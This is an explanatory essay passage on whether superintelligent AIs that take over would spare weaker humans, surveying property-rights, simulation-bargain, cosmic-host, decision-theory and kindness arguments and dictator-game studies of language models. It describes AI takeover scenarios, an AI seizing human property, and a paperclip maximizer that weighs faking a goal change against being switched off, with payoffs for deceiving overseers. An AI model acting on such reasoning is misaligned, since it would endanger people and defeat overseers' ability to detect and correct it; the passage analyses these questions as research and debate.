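Suppose ten AIs own 100 units each and humans own 50 altogether. If the AIs seize and divide the human property, each gains 5. But if the seizure gives each AI a chance p of later losing its own 100 units, its expected loss is 100p. Robbing the humans is therefore a mistake if p is more than 5 per cent. If humans own less, a smaller chance of later robbery is enough to protect them.

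Assadi asks why the other American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because, if they did, nobody would trust property rights anywhere in the country. This is plausible, but Americans also care about Alaskans, as he accepts, and many have friends or relatives there. He also notes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, but a court would punish Amazon if it did.

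Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. If you see a farmer take eggs from his hen, you do not conclude that he will steal from you. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for signs of dishonesty, or build another AI together to look after their shared interests. Humans could not check such arrangements well enough to take part. In the example, p could be close to zero.

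They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They expect the humans living there would soon hold the real power, even if nobody could predict when or how the laws would change. The AIs might not have to break the law, since they could vote for a land tax that humans without an income could not pay, while every AI kept the title to its land.

The history of Native Americans seems to support this reply. Settlers continued to trust each other's land titles after the United States expelled the Cherokees despite its treaties with them. The settlers respected some people's property and not others', and those whose property was respected felt safe. Assadi argues, however, that the expulsion made other tribes less willing to trust the United States' offers, and that the wars that followed were more costly as a result.

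Assadi's best answer is that AIs might not agree on where to draw the line. If they developed gradually and worked in organisations alongside humans, a dispute might set one mixed group against another rather than AIs against humans. A slower AI might also worry that the faster ones would exclude it next, and so defend human property to protect its own. This gives humans some hope while there are many AIs that cannot fully trust each other. Assadi concedes that humans would have no such hope if one AI could defeat everyone else, because that AI would not need anyone's trust.

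## Uncertainty about one's own rank

An AI that could defeat everyone on Earth might still not know whether it is the strongest agent there is. In the jungle model, every agent knows the ranking, but real agents can be wrong about who is stronger than they are. An unsure agent may have reason to treat weaker agents as it hopes stronger ones will treat it.

### Seneca's rule

In his first-century Letter 47, translated as *On Master and Slave*, the Roman philosopher Seneca tells slave-owners to "treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters". Whenever a man thinks of his power over a slave, he should remember that a master would have just as much power over him. If he objects that he has no master, Seneca replies that he is still young and may yet have one. In the version that Roman Letters publishes, Seneca recalls that when German tribes defeated the general Varus, young men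 on their way to becoming senators ended up as shepherds and keepers of huts.

The golden rule is to treat others as one would like to be treated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* explains that traditional cultures often took "others" to mean only one's relatives and people of one's own class, sex or occupation. Seneca, however, applies the rule to people far below oneself.

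This is hard to fault as moral advice, but it doesn't show why a selfish man should follow it, because how he treats his slaves doesn't affect how a master would treat him. A German chief who captured a Roman officer would presumably set him to work whether or not the officer had been kind to his slaves in Rome.

The rule also requires more than Seneca did. *The Home as a Microcosm of the State* (Sententiae Antiquae, 2021) points out that he wanted masters to treat slaves better but seems to have accepted slavery itself. A captured officer would surely hope to be freed, not just treated better.

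### An alliance with strangers

In 2024 a contributor to LessWrong argued that even a strong agent has reason to spare weaker ones, because it might one day meet a stronger one. On this view, an agent that spares weaker ones in effect joins an alliance of all the agents that do the same, some of which are stronger than it is. If it meets a stronger member, that member will recognise its conduct and spare it in turn. Members need not have met before, because each can work out the rule alone. The alliance should also be larger than any other, because it is open to agents of every strength.

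The contributor was thinking mainly of superintelligent AIs and alien civilisations. An AI that had taken over the Earth might leave humans a small protected region, because doing so would use very little compared with what the AI could lose to a vengeful alliance.

A sceptical commenter answered with a story in which the last gazelle takes little comfort from the thought that an alien may someday punish the lions. The contributor replied that dragons can kill lions, so a rational lion needs allies. The commenter responded that a lion looking around a big, empty universe would ask, "What Dragons?" Some lions may believe in dragons anyway, the commenter argued, but those that don't will eat more gazelles and have more cubs.

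The alliance argument combines three reasons for sparing the weak, which depend on different assumptions. A stronger agent might find out that an agent spared the weak and reward it. An agent's choice might also be evidence of what stronger agents choose, even if they never hear of it. Finally, an agent might do best to settle on a policy before it learns how strong it is.

### If a stronger agent finds out

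Suppose civilisations meet in order of strength. Each one finds a weaker one and can either share with it or rob it. Sharing gives each of them 2, while robbing gives the robber 3 and the victim nothing. Later, with probability p, a still stronger civilisation arrives and faces the same choice. By custom, each civilisation shares with those that shared and robs those that robbed.

A civilisation that robs a weaker one gains 1 now and loses 2 if a stronger one arrives, which has probability p. Sharing is therefore at least as good as robbing when 2p ≥ 1, or p ≥ 0.5. The stronger civilisation has the same reason to keep the custom of sharing, because one stronger still may arrive later. In this example, the weak get their share even though no civilisation cares about any other.

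But the custom requires good records. Suppose the second civilisation robs the first, and the third robs the second as a punishment. If the fourth robs all robbers, whatever their reasons, the third will not dare to punish anyone. The fourth therefore has to know why the third robbed the second, which requires knowing what happened to the first. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) suggests that civilisations might meet only at the borders of their territories, where they could verify little about what happened inside. If so, a civilisation that had exterminated its neighbours could deny that it ever had any.

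Robbing everyone is equally stable, because a civilisation that expects stronger ones to rob it whatever it does gains nothing by sharing. A custom of sparing only those who have put up enough statues is just as stable, provided that everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

The custom is weakest at the top, because a civilisation that knows nobody is above it will rob. The custom then unravels down the ranking, just as the baron's restraint did when everybody knew his final year. Another commenter on the alliance argument raised this difficulty. The contributor replied that no agent could be sure of being at the top, because the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and others may have had a long head start. If so, the unravelling never starts, because no civilisation knows that it ranks highest. The weak are then safe because the strong don't know their own rank, and they become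 less safe as the strong learn more.

### If one's choice is evidence

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a kind of cooperation that does not depend on being observed. In a 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he considered a prisoner's dilemma between people who reason equally well and know it. Because they face the same problem, they should all reach the same answer, so either everyone cooperates or everyone cheats. Each of them does better if everyone cooperates. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

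Hofstadter asked twenty friends to each choose once, on their own, whether to cooperate with or cheat all the others. Fourteen cheated and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each. Hofstadter had picked people he thought clever, so equally clever people facing the same problem evidently don't always reach the same answer.

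To apply this to weaker agents, let p be the chance of meeting a stronger agent, V the value of its mercy, and c the cost of sparing the weak. Let d be the rise in the probability that the stronger agent spares you, given that you spare others. Sparing the weak pays if

p × d × V > c.

Suppose p is 0.05, V is 100 and c is 1. If d is 0.1, the left side is 0.5, so sparing the weak is not worthwhile. If d is 0.3, the left side is 1.5, and sparing them is worthwhile. The break-even value of d is 0.2.

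Almost everything depends on d, the difference between your chance of being spared if you spare others and your chance if you don't. It is easy to overestimate d because both chances can be high while the difference between them is small. If nine out of ten strong agents spare the weak whatever anyone else does, both chances are 90 per cent and d is zero. A selfish agent would then have no reason of this sort to spare others.

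For d to be large, the stronger agent must be likely to choose in much the same way as you do. This is plausible for an exact copy of you, but a stronger agent is more likely to have a different history, different goals and better information. *What can we say about the cosmic host* makes a similar point about civilisations in distant parts of the universe, which could cooperate in this way only to the extent that their decision procedures were similar.

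Agents that reason in exactly the same way may still reach different conclusions because they are in different positions. Suppose two agents use the formula, and both think d is 0.3. The weaker one has a 5 per cent chance of meeting a superior, so it gets 1.5 and spares those below it. The stronger one has fewer agents above it and puts its chance at 2 per cent, so it gets 0.6 and does not spare those below it. If the weaker agent realises this, it should conclude that the stronger one will not spare it, regardless of how it treats those below it, and lower d to zero.

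Decision theorists also disagree about whether evidence of this kind should affect a choice at all. Buying a yacht is good evidence that someone is rich, but it doesn't make them rich. Causal decision theorists say that an agent should consider only what its action brings about, and sparing a weak agent here does not change the mind of a stranger in another galaxy. An agent that follows this view will ignore d, however large it is. Evidential decision theorists reply that an agent should choose whatever it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen.

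Nate Soares, who helped develop a decision theory under which agents cooperate with their copies, argued in 2022 that following such a theory would not make a superintelligence generous to humans. Like PrudentBot, agents that follow it will generally defect against a partner that cooperates no matter what they do, such as a rock with "cooperate" painted on it. A weak agent at the mercy of a strong one usually can't make its cooperation depend on what the strong one does either.

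Soares allows an exception. Suppose some of the other players are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with those who would also cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs from Gauthier's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates gets 2/3. An agent that cheats the rocks gets 1 from each rock and 1/3 from everyone else, which averages only 0.4 if one player in ten is a rock. The agent should therefore cheat the rocks only if they make up more than half of the players. Soares doubts that a superintelligence would meet many agents who defended rocks, or that they would have enough to offer. Both this view and the contributor's belief that the alliance is large are guesses about which agents exist elsewhere in the universe.

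### Choosing before one knows one's rank

Two princes are waiting to hear which will inherit the throne, and each thinks his chance is one half. The new king could seize his brother's estates, in which case he would gain 1 and his brother would lose 10. If either prince would do this as king, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. Both would gain by swearing now to leave the other's estates alone.

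Then one of them becomes king. He now gains 1 by breaking his oath and no longer risks being the other brother. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes between the strategy that is best given what an agent knows when it chooses and the strategy that turns out to be best. Swearing the oath was best while the princes were uncertain, but the king does better to break it. As with Gauthier's constrained agent, something has to stop him from changing his mind, such as a loyal garrison that he cannot dismiss from the estates.

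According to some theories of rational choice, he should keep the oath anyway. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticises the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, discusses an example with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. A very good predictor put $1 million in the other only if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. You can see that both boxes are full. Taking both will certainly get you $1,000 more, but people who would take both rarely find the million there. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that you should take only the million. Their critic thinks you should take both, since the money is already in front of you.

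The king also knows that he has the crown. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, he may still have a reason to be the kind of man who would have kept the oath, even though keeping it is now to his disadvantage. But he has this reason only if his brother would have done the same for him. A farmer never had an even chance of being the cow, and the cow could not have sworn an oath. A strong agent may also never have been uncertain about its rank at a time when it could make a commitment. If it first considers the question when it is already at the top, the argument gives it a reason only if it cares about what it would have chosen in a situation it was never in.

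We also should not expect most powerful agents to think like this. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that a decision theory can recommend the choices with the highest expected value by its own standard without giving the agents who follow it more resources.

### Ignorance that is only imagined

The princes don't know who will be king, whereas John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine such ignorance. In papers from the 1950s, Harsanyi argued that someone makes a moral judgement about a society when she chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. She should then prefer the society with the highest average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls placed the people who choose their society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their class, talents or strength and cannot assign odds to them. He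 thought they would refuse to gamble, and would first secure everyone's basic liberties and then make the worst-off as well off as possible.

The two methods can lead to different treatment of the weak. Suppose a society of ten could have either nine masters with a utility of 100 each and one slave with 0, or ten equals with 60 each. The average is 90 with slavery and 60 without, so Harsanyi's chooser would accept slavery if these were the actual utilities. Rawls's chooser would choose equality, because the worst position is then 60 instead of 0.

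A real master knows that he ranks above the slave in the power ordering. He can agree that he would choose equality behind the veil and still ask why he should act on that choice. Rawls answers that it would be unfair to let accidents of birth decide the rules, which is a good answer to someone who wants to be fair. But a master who doesn't want to be fair has made no mistake about his own prospects, so the veil gives him no new reason to free anyone. Seneca's warning does give him a reason if he might really be captured, but only in proportion to that chance.

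### Paying an AI that might be in a simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests a way to keep even an agent at the top of its own world uncertain of its rank for long enough to affect how it treats weaker agents. Suppose that some human civilisations build superintelligence that shares their values and settle a large part of the universe. They could run many simulations of societies like ours at the moment an AI takes over. If a simulated AI spares the humans, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, it gets at most a server to run on.

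An AI that has just taken over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let q be its probability that it is. If it spares the humans, it gives up one planet when the world is real and gains ten when it is not. Sparing them pays when

10q > 1 − q,

which means that q must be more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If q is one half, the AI can expect to gain 4.5 planets.

Before the AI becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated, it also has to bind itself never to harm the humans on Earth. The simulators treat any attempt to check first as a refusal. The AI may later discover that its world is real, but by then it has changed its own code. Matolcsi's plan combines a reward from a stronger agent with a policy that the AI adopts before it knows its rank. The plan could restrain an agent that is the strongest in its world, which most of the other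 mechanisms cannot do.

Matolcsi wrote the post partly as a reply to Soares, who had objected to several similar plans. One was to get half of the universe from an AI and use that half to compensate simulated copies of it. Soares pointed out that the humans could never return more than the AI had given up. Matolcsi avoids this problem by asking for one planet and compensating the AI with resources from worlds where humans won.

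Soares also doubted that there are enough such worlds. If humanity's success requires the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses, the chance is about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the winners could hardly get back a single star by trading. Matolcsi thinks this is far too pessimistic. He adds that the winners need not have started from our present situation, since a civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago could be similar enough. If success is rare, those who succeed can also run more simulations.

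Another objection is that simulators might want anything. Soares asks why they would reward an AI for kindness rather than for being good at pursuing its own goals. If one simulator gives an AI ten planets for sparing humans, and another equally likely one gives it ten for wiping them out quickly, the two incentives cancel out. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of people like us have more reason than most to simulate this moment in history. This seems plausible, but the descendants of AIs that took over might be interested in it too.

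By sparing the humans, the AI may also lose much more than a planet. It might want to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach while it delays launching them. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi answers that the simulators could see how much the AI expected to lose and give it more than that.

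He does not claim that the plan is safe. The AI might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. It might also kill a great many people while taking over, because losing part of its reward would matter less to it than losing the race to another AI. And some AIs might want things so horrible that nobody should give them ten planets.

The simulators spend resources because they care about people in other worlds. Both the plan and the story of the all-powerful guardian have to assume this concern. In the plan, though, the AI behaves well merely because a guardian might exist.

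### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers a much wider range of possible superiors. He uses "cosmic host" for any beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be simulators, distant civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. Its members may have norms, and we may have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms and to build AIs that do so.

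This means that Seneca's master could have many masters of his own. But deferring to the strong is different from caring about the weak. Bostrom describes a good cosmic citizen as one that respects the preferences of the host. He mentions that the host might care about individuals in places it doesn't control, which would help the weak if true. He also lists ways the host might distribute influence over its norms, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of available energy, and more votes for the powerful. If votes depend on energy, the norms might treat those with very little of it no better than if the strong simply did as they liked.

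He accepts that the prudential reasons may not last, because some depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. He compares this to a moral being who would prefer us to choose behind a veil of ignorance, while self-interest still roughly agrees with morality. Once we know our position, the two may conflict. To illustrate a moral reason, he describes a passenger in a sleeping compartment who wants the window shut when everyone else wants it open. The passenger may have a reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to impose his will, but someone who cares only about the draught will shut it.

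*What can we say about the cosmic host* divides Bostrom's case into five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of these preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. Civilisations might instead ignore everyone else, hide, or shut down for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. A low probability could still matter if the stakes were high enough, but an agent would also need to know what the host wanted from it.

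### Which weaker beings count

A selfish agent that wants mercy from a stronger one is tempted to spare only agents at or above its own level. For example, an AI might respect other AIs' property but not ours.

The contributor who proposed the alliance asked what would stop a stronger AI from drawing the line just above the first AI. If every agent draws the line just below itself, the strongest agent's line excludes everyone else. An agent that hopes for mercy from stronger agents therefore has a reason to avoid that policy, at least if their choices depend on its own.

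However, an agent can draw a line that does not depend on its own rank. Suppose all strong agents spare any being that can use language. An AI that follows this rule is safe from much stronger agents because it can talk. Humans are safe too, but cows are not. Protecting cows would not make the AI any safer, so the argument gives it no reason to include them. Another commenter asked whether humans were reliably trading with mosquitoes or buffalo. The contributor replied that true cooperation would include them, and that humans do not yet cooperate in this way.

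The amount of protection is as uncertain as its scope. An agent that spares the weak as insurance will look for the least it can do that still earns it protection. The contributor expected this to be a small island where a weak civilisation could flourish while its protectors gathered strength elsewhere. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving humans free on Earth, but also two for killing everyone and running their uploaded minds on a computer, if the copies were conscious. An AI that valued the convenience of the second option at more than eight planets would choose it.

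## Concern for others built into an agent's goals

An AI that cared what people wanted would have a reason to do more for them than insurance against stronger agents requires, even if it knew that no stronger agent existed. But it is difficult to explain how an AI would come to care.

### What it is to prefer another's preferences

An agent gives weight to another's preferences when a change in what the other wants changes what the agent wants for them. Suppose a mother wants her son to become a doctor, and he wants that too. Her wish may have nothing to do with his. Suppose he then decides to become a cellist instead. If she is glad to see him at the conservatory, she was giving weight to his preference, but if she still wants him to study medicine, her preference only happened to match his.

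We can write this as a formula. Let u1 measure how well things go for the strong agent, leaving aside any concern it has, and let u2 measure how far the weaker agent gets what it wants. The strong agent tries to make

u1 + w·u2

as large as possible, where w is the weight it gives to the weaker agent. An indifferent agent has a w of 0, Pearce's impartial agent has a w of 1, and a spiteful agent has a w below 0. The formula assumes a common scale for the two agents' satisfaction, which is as hard to establish here as it was for Jane and the cow.

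The strong agent takes something only when its own gain is larger than w times the weaker agent's loss, where w is the weight it gives that loss. Suppose it wants to dam a valley, and the villagers who live there would lose 10,000. With a w of 0.001, their loss counts for 10. If the dam is worth 500 to the agent and there is nowhere else to build it, the agent floods the valley. It would decide against the dam only if w were at least 0.05.

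Now suppose there is an empty valley nearby where a dam would be worth 495. Flooding the village gains the agent only 5 more, which is less than 10, so it builds in the empty valley. A very small weight can save the villagers if the agent has an alternative that is nearly as good. A stronger agent might have more valleys to choose from, but it might also have a use for all of them.

How much a caring agent gives away depends on more than w. Suppose each doubling of an agent's resources adds the same amount to its satisfaction. A strong agent that divides a stock of resources between itself and a weaker agent then does best to give away the share

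w / (1 + w).

With a weight w of 0.001, the weaker agent gets about 1,000 units out of a million, or a million out of a billion, so it gets richer as the stronger one does. But if every extra unit adds the same satisfaction no matter how much an agent already has, giving one away lowers the stronger agent's satisfaction by 1 and raises it by only w, so an agent with any weight below 1 gives nothing.

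### When both agents care

Two agents may each care about the other's total satisfaction, including the part that comes from caring. Write U1 and U2 for the totals:

U1 = u1 + w·U2

U2 = u2 + w·U1

Putting the second equation into the first gives

U1 = (u1 + w·u2) / (1 − w²).

Suppose two sisters are having dinner. The first gets 6 units of enjoyment from her own meal, the second gets 3 from hers, and w is 0.5. The first sister's total is (6 + 1.5) / 0.75 = 10, and the second's is (3 + 3) / 0.75 = 8. These totals satisfy the original equations, since 6 plus half of 8 is 10, and 3 plus half of 10 is 8.

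Their concern makes both sisters happier, but it does not make either more generous. Dividing by 0.75 increases the value of every option by the same proportion, so the first sister ranks her options as she would if she maximised u1 + w·u2. A weak agent therefore gets no extra protection by loving the strong agent back.

If w is 1, the formula divides by zero. The first sister's total would have to be 6 plus the second's total, which is itself 3 plus the first's, so her total would have to be 9 more than itself, which is impossible. The first sister enjoys the second's pleasure, the second enjoys the first's enjoyment of it, and so on. With a w of 0.5, each step is half as strong as the one before, so the sum is finite, but with a w of 1 the steps never weaken and the sum has no limit. Impartial agents can avoid the problem by counting only each other's enjoyment of the meal, which gives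 each sister a total of 9.

### Relatives and neighbours

Khafra thought that natural selection, including kin selection, had given humans their concern for others. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours helping a relative. A gene for helping tends to spread if

r·b > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If a bird gives up one chick of its own to help its sister raise three more, then r·b is 1.5 and the gene spreads.

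This is the rule about taking, with r in place of w. It explains why some very strong agents care a great deal about very weak ones, as parents do about their babies. But this concern depends on kinship, not relative strength. A lioness could overpower both her own cubs and a gazelle's young, but she is gentle with her cubs and eats the young gazelles.

Even a parent's concern does not quite follow the child's preferences. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that a mother is equally related to all her offspring, while each of them is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Suppose another month of milk would benefit a calf by 3 units but set back its future full siblings by 4. The cow does better to stop nursing, because the loss is larger than the gain. The calf still wants the milk, because it counts its siblings' loss at half, or 2.

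Trivers argued in 1971 that selection can favour helping not only kin but also unrelated individuals who are likely to return the favour, and that feelings like gratitude and guilt help people keep such exchanges going. This may explain why people care about their neighbours, but not why they would care about a powerless agent, which has no favours to return. Selection also gave people feelings that respond to cries and large eyes, like those of puppies, and concern for animals is probably in part a side effect of these feelings. Similarly, a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's begging sets off the same response as the begging of the warbler's own young.

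As khafra said, a paperclip maximizer has no such history. A designer could still build concern for others into a machine, or a machine could pick some up from the people it learns from. But that concern would come from the design or the training, so an equally powerful machine with a different designer might have none.

### A machine that rewrites its own goals

A machine might also give itself concern for others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AGI, a machine with general intelligence like a human's, that wants only paperclips. It expects its programmers to switch it off because its interests clash with theirs. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them.

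The machine therefore changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it will make more paperclips that way than if they switch it off. It then realises that everyone else has good reason to fear it, and adds the flourishing of humanity to its goals. It also rewrites its code so that people can easily see what it wants. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

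Building concern for others into an agent's goals would solve the rising kingdom's problem of making a believable promise before it becomes strong. It would also turn restraint into concern, because the machine would start caring about people when doing so benefits it, but would keep caring after the benefit ended.

The difficulty is that the machine would do even better by pretending. Suppose it will make 100 paperclips if it keeps its old goal and nobody stops it, and 50 if it really changes. People leave it alone if they believe it has changed. If it is only pretending, they find out with probability d, and they then succeed in switching it off with probability s. The machine can expect

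50 if it really changes,

100(1 − d·s) if it pretends.

The machine does better to change its goal only if d·s is more than 0.5. If both chances are 0.9, pretending gives it 19, so it changes. If people are certain to see through the pretence but have only a 0.4 chance of stopping the machine, pretending gives it 60, so it keeps its old goal. The result is the same if the two chances are swapped. So people must be able both to read the machine's goals and to stop it. They must also be able to recognise a real change, or the machine would gain nothing by making one.

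Miller and colleagues accept both limits. They say a machine will probably change its goals in this way only if it cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe what it wants. They say a machine that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably not change. They think Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal fails where a more intelligent machine would see more reason to adopt other agents' goals. But they say the thesis applies in full to an agent far stronger than everyone around it.

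In the story, the machine adopts people's preferences while they are still stronger than it is, and they become weaker only later. Its concern is left over from when it was weak, so a machine that was never weak would not have it. The machine in the story would also have no reason of this kind to adopt the preferences of cows, who could never have switched it off.

The concern might not last, either. Other agents may suspect that the machine has hidden a program that will one day restore its old goal. The machine in the story suspects this too, and searches itself for such a program. The machine might also change its goals again. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that each agree to value both things equally. They then meet a more threatening machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and agree to share its goals to avoid a war. After these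 two changes, the original paperclip maximizer hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing from the start any change that would be bad for its earlier goals.

### Whether AIs might care a little

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs might care slightly about weak agents even without such a bargain. In an online exchange with Nate Soares in 2023, he pointed out that humans give some weight to the preferences of creatures that have no power over them. People kill cows, but generally to get something they want, such as beef. Christiano thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting any weak agents that existed.

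The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a powerful AI could save people by leaving them that light and still use all the rest. Christiano's opponents seemed to think it about 90 per cent likely that an AI would care less than a trillionth as much about weak agents as about everything else. He found this strange because humans, the only intelligent species we know of, care a million times more than that. He also argued that a mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind one. AIs learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for at least seeming kind.

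Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He disagreed with people who thought those deaths nearly certain.

The usual reply is that human kindness depends on accidents of human history. *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that kindness merely went along with reproductive success among our ancestors, and that its details could be filled in many ways. A very different mind would probably fill them in differently, and people might not recognise the result as kindness. Christiano answered that his opponents had listed about ten separate causes of human kindness without showing that humans were unusual in having them. If there are many causes, other minds are likely to have some of them too. This is a good answer to anyone almost certain that AIs will not care. But we have only one example of a clever species,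 which doesn't tell us much about how common kindness is.

Soares's second objection was that an AI might care about the wrong thing. It might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived, or improve people until they were no longer recognisable. Soares suspected that humans who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano replied that people who want to help someone usually try something else when they see that he hates their help. Other participants added that an AI unsure what was best for people could leave them alone. They argued that almost any view of what fish want implies that we should not kill them all. Soares moved a little towards Christiano's view, and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but change them in ways it preferred.

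In trying to define the right kind of caring, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want us to kill them, for example, that is already a reason not to. Caring about happiness is not enough, because an agent that wanted as much pleasure as possible might turn people into whatever material can feel the most pleasure. Giving weight to every preference would also be a mistake, because some people enjoy cruelty.

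Carlsmith thinks niceness also includes respect for boundaries, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a garden is worth 10 to its owner and 11 to his neighbour. An impartial neighbour with a w of 1 would take it, but one who respected property would leave it alone, even if he cared much less about the owner. A weak agent may therefore be safer with someone who respects boundaries than with someone who is perfectly impartial.

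He is describing human ethics at its best and leaves open whether AIs will share it. He adds that niceness also has practical benefits, but these often come from letting agents of roughly equal power live together without fighting, so the most powerful agent would gain less from it.

Competition may also wear down any slight concern agents have for others, since generous agents grow more slowly. Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which so many machines compete for what they need to survive that each has to give up nearly everything it originally wanted.

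For very small amounts of concern, though, this would take a long time. Suppose two AIs grow equally fast, except that one gives away a millionth of its wealth every year. After a thousand years it is only 0.1 per cent behind. After a million years it has about 37 per cent as much as the other. One participant in the debate pointed out that it could also wait until the competition was over before giving anything away, and so lose nothing in the meantime. But people have to survive until then, and as with the dam, a small amount of concern protects them only while sparing them takes few resources. If the AIs' industry heated the oceans until they boiled, keeping people alive would require enormous shelters, and an AI that valued people at a millionth of its resources might decide that the shelters would take too much.

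### Giving to someone who cannot respond

Economists use the dictator game to study how people treat someone who is powerless. One player divides a sum of money, and the other has to accept the result. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), many researchers consider the game a pure measure of concern for others, because the recipient cannot repay the dictator or reject the offer. In the experiments on extortion, by contrast, the weaker players could at least refuse to cooperate.

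Christoph Engel's *Dictator games: A meta study* (2011) combined the results of over a hundred papers. Dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. More than a third gave nothing, and about one in six split it equally. If each doubling of a player's money adds the same satisfaction, someone who gives 28 per cent puts a weight w of 28/72, or about 0.39, on the other player's satisfaction relative to their own. This would be a lot of concern for a stranger, and far more than the weights discussed in the debate about AI.

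*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, by the economist John List (2007), suggests that giving in these games does not simply reflect concern for the recipient. Both players had $5, and one of them, the dictator, had another $5 that he could share. About seven in ten dictators gave something. In another group, dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and about a third gave anything. When dictators could take up to all $5, about one in ten gave.

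If the first group had given out of concern for the recipient, the option of taking should have made little difference. Someone who would rather give $1 than keep it has no reason to want the recipient to have less. Many of the dictators were probably trying not to look mean. They gave a little when giving nothing was the worst they could do, but when they could take the recipient's money, giving nothing looked decent. In another version, where both players had worked for their money, about two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, which looks more like respect for property than concern for the recipient.

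*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly notes that gifts may reflect altruism, a norm of fairness or the giver's self-image. The version with taking is a bigger problem for the threshold claim because it is also the closest to real life, where strong agents can usually take as well as give.

### Language models as dictators

Language models often give more than people do. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from different companies, usually with $10 to divide. They worded the instructions in ten neutral ways and asked each version ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

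Most of the models tended to split the money equally. When they did not, they were more likely to give away more than half than to keep more than half, though Alibaba's Qwen was more selfish than the others. The models from DeepSeek and Anthropic almost always split it equally. Google's Gemini was much less consistent, and gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Concern for the recipient could hardly explain this difference, since both names refer to the same currency.

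Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may treat an equal split as the safe answer, or may have no interests of their own. A model has no obvious use for $10, so it may lose nothing by giving it away. In the formula, its gain from keeping the money would then be zero, so any w above zero, however small, would make it generous. We therefore cannot learn from the experiment how much the model would give up if it wanted something.

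Small changes in the instructions can also have large effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave the model Llama-3.1-8B 100 units to divide, and changed one word in its description of the player:

| Description | Average share given |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4% |
| Generous | 49.1% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, to find the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish versions. When they set some of these features to their values from the selfish version while the model was playing as a generous person, it gave 10.3 percentage points less. Changing the same number of other features, chosen at random from the 2,048, made a difference of only 0.6 points.

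The researchers could also shift the model's behaviour without telling it to be generous or selfish. They derived a pattern from the dictator game and added it to the model's internal activity in a game where an investor hands money to a partner who may return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4 per cent, but it invested 43.2 per cent when pushed in the generous direction and 2.8 per cent when pushed in the selfish one. The same pattern hardly affected its answers to reasoning questions, so it did not simply raise or lower every number.

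This is fairly good evidence that something inside the model controls how much it gives in more than one game. This finding might eventually help people read a machine's goals, as the paperclip maximizer story requires. But anyone who can alter a model's internal activity can also make it less generous, and a model strong enough to alter its own activity could do the same to itself.

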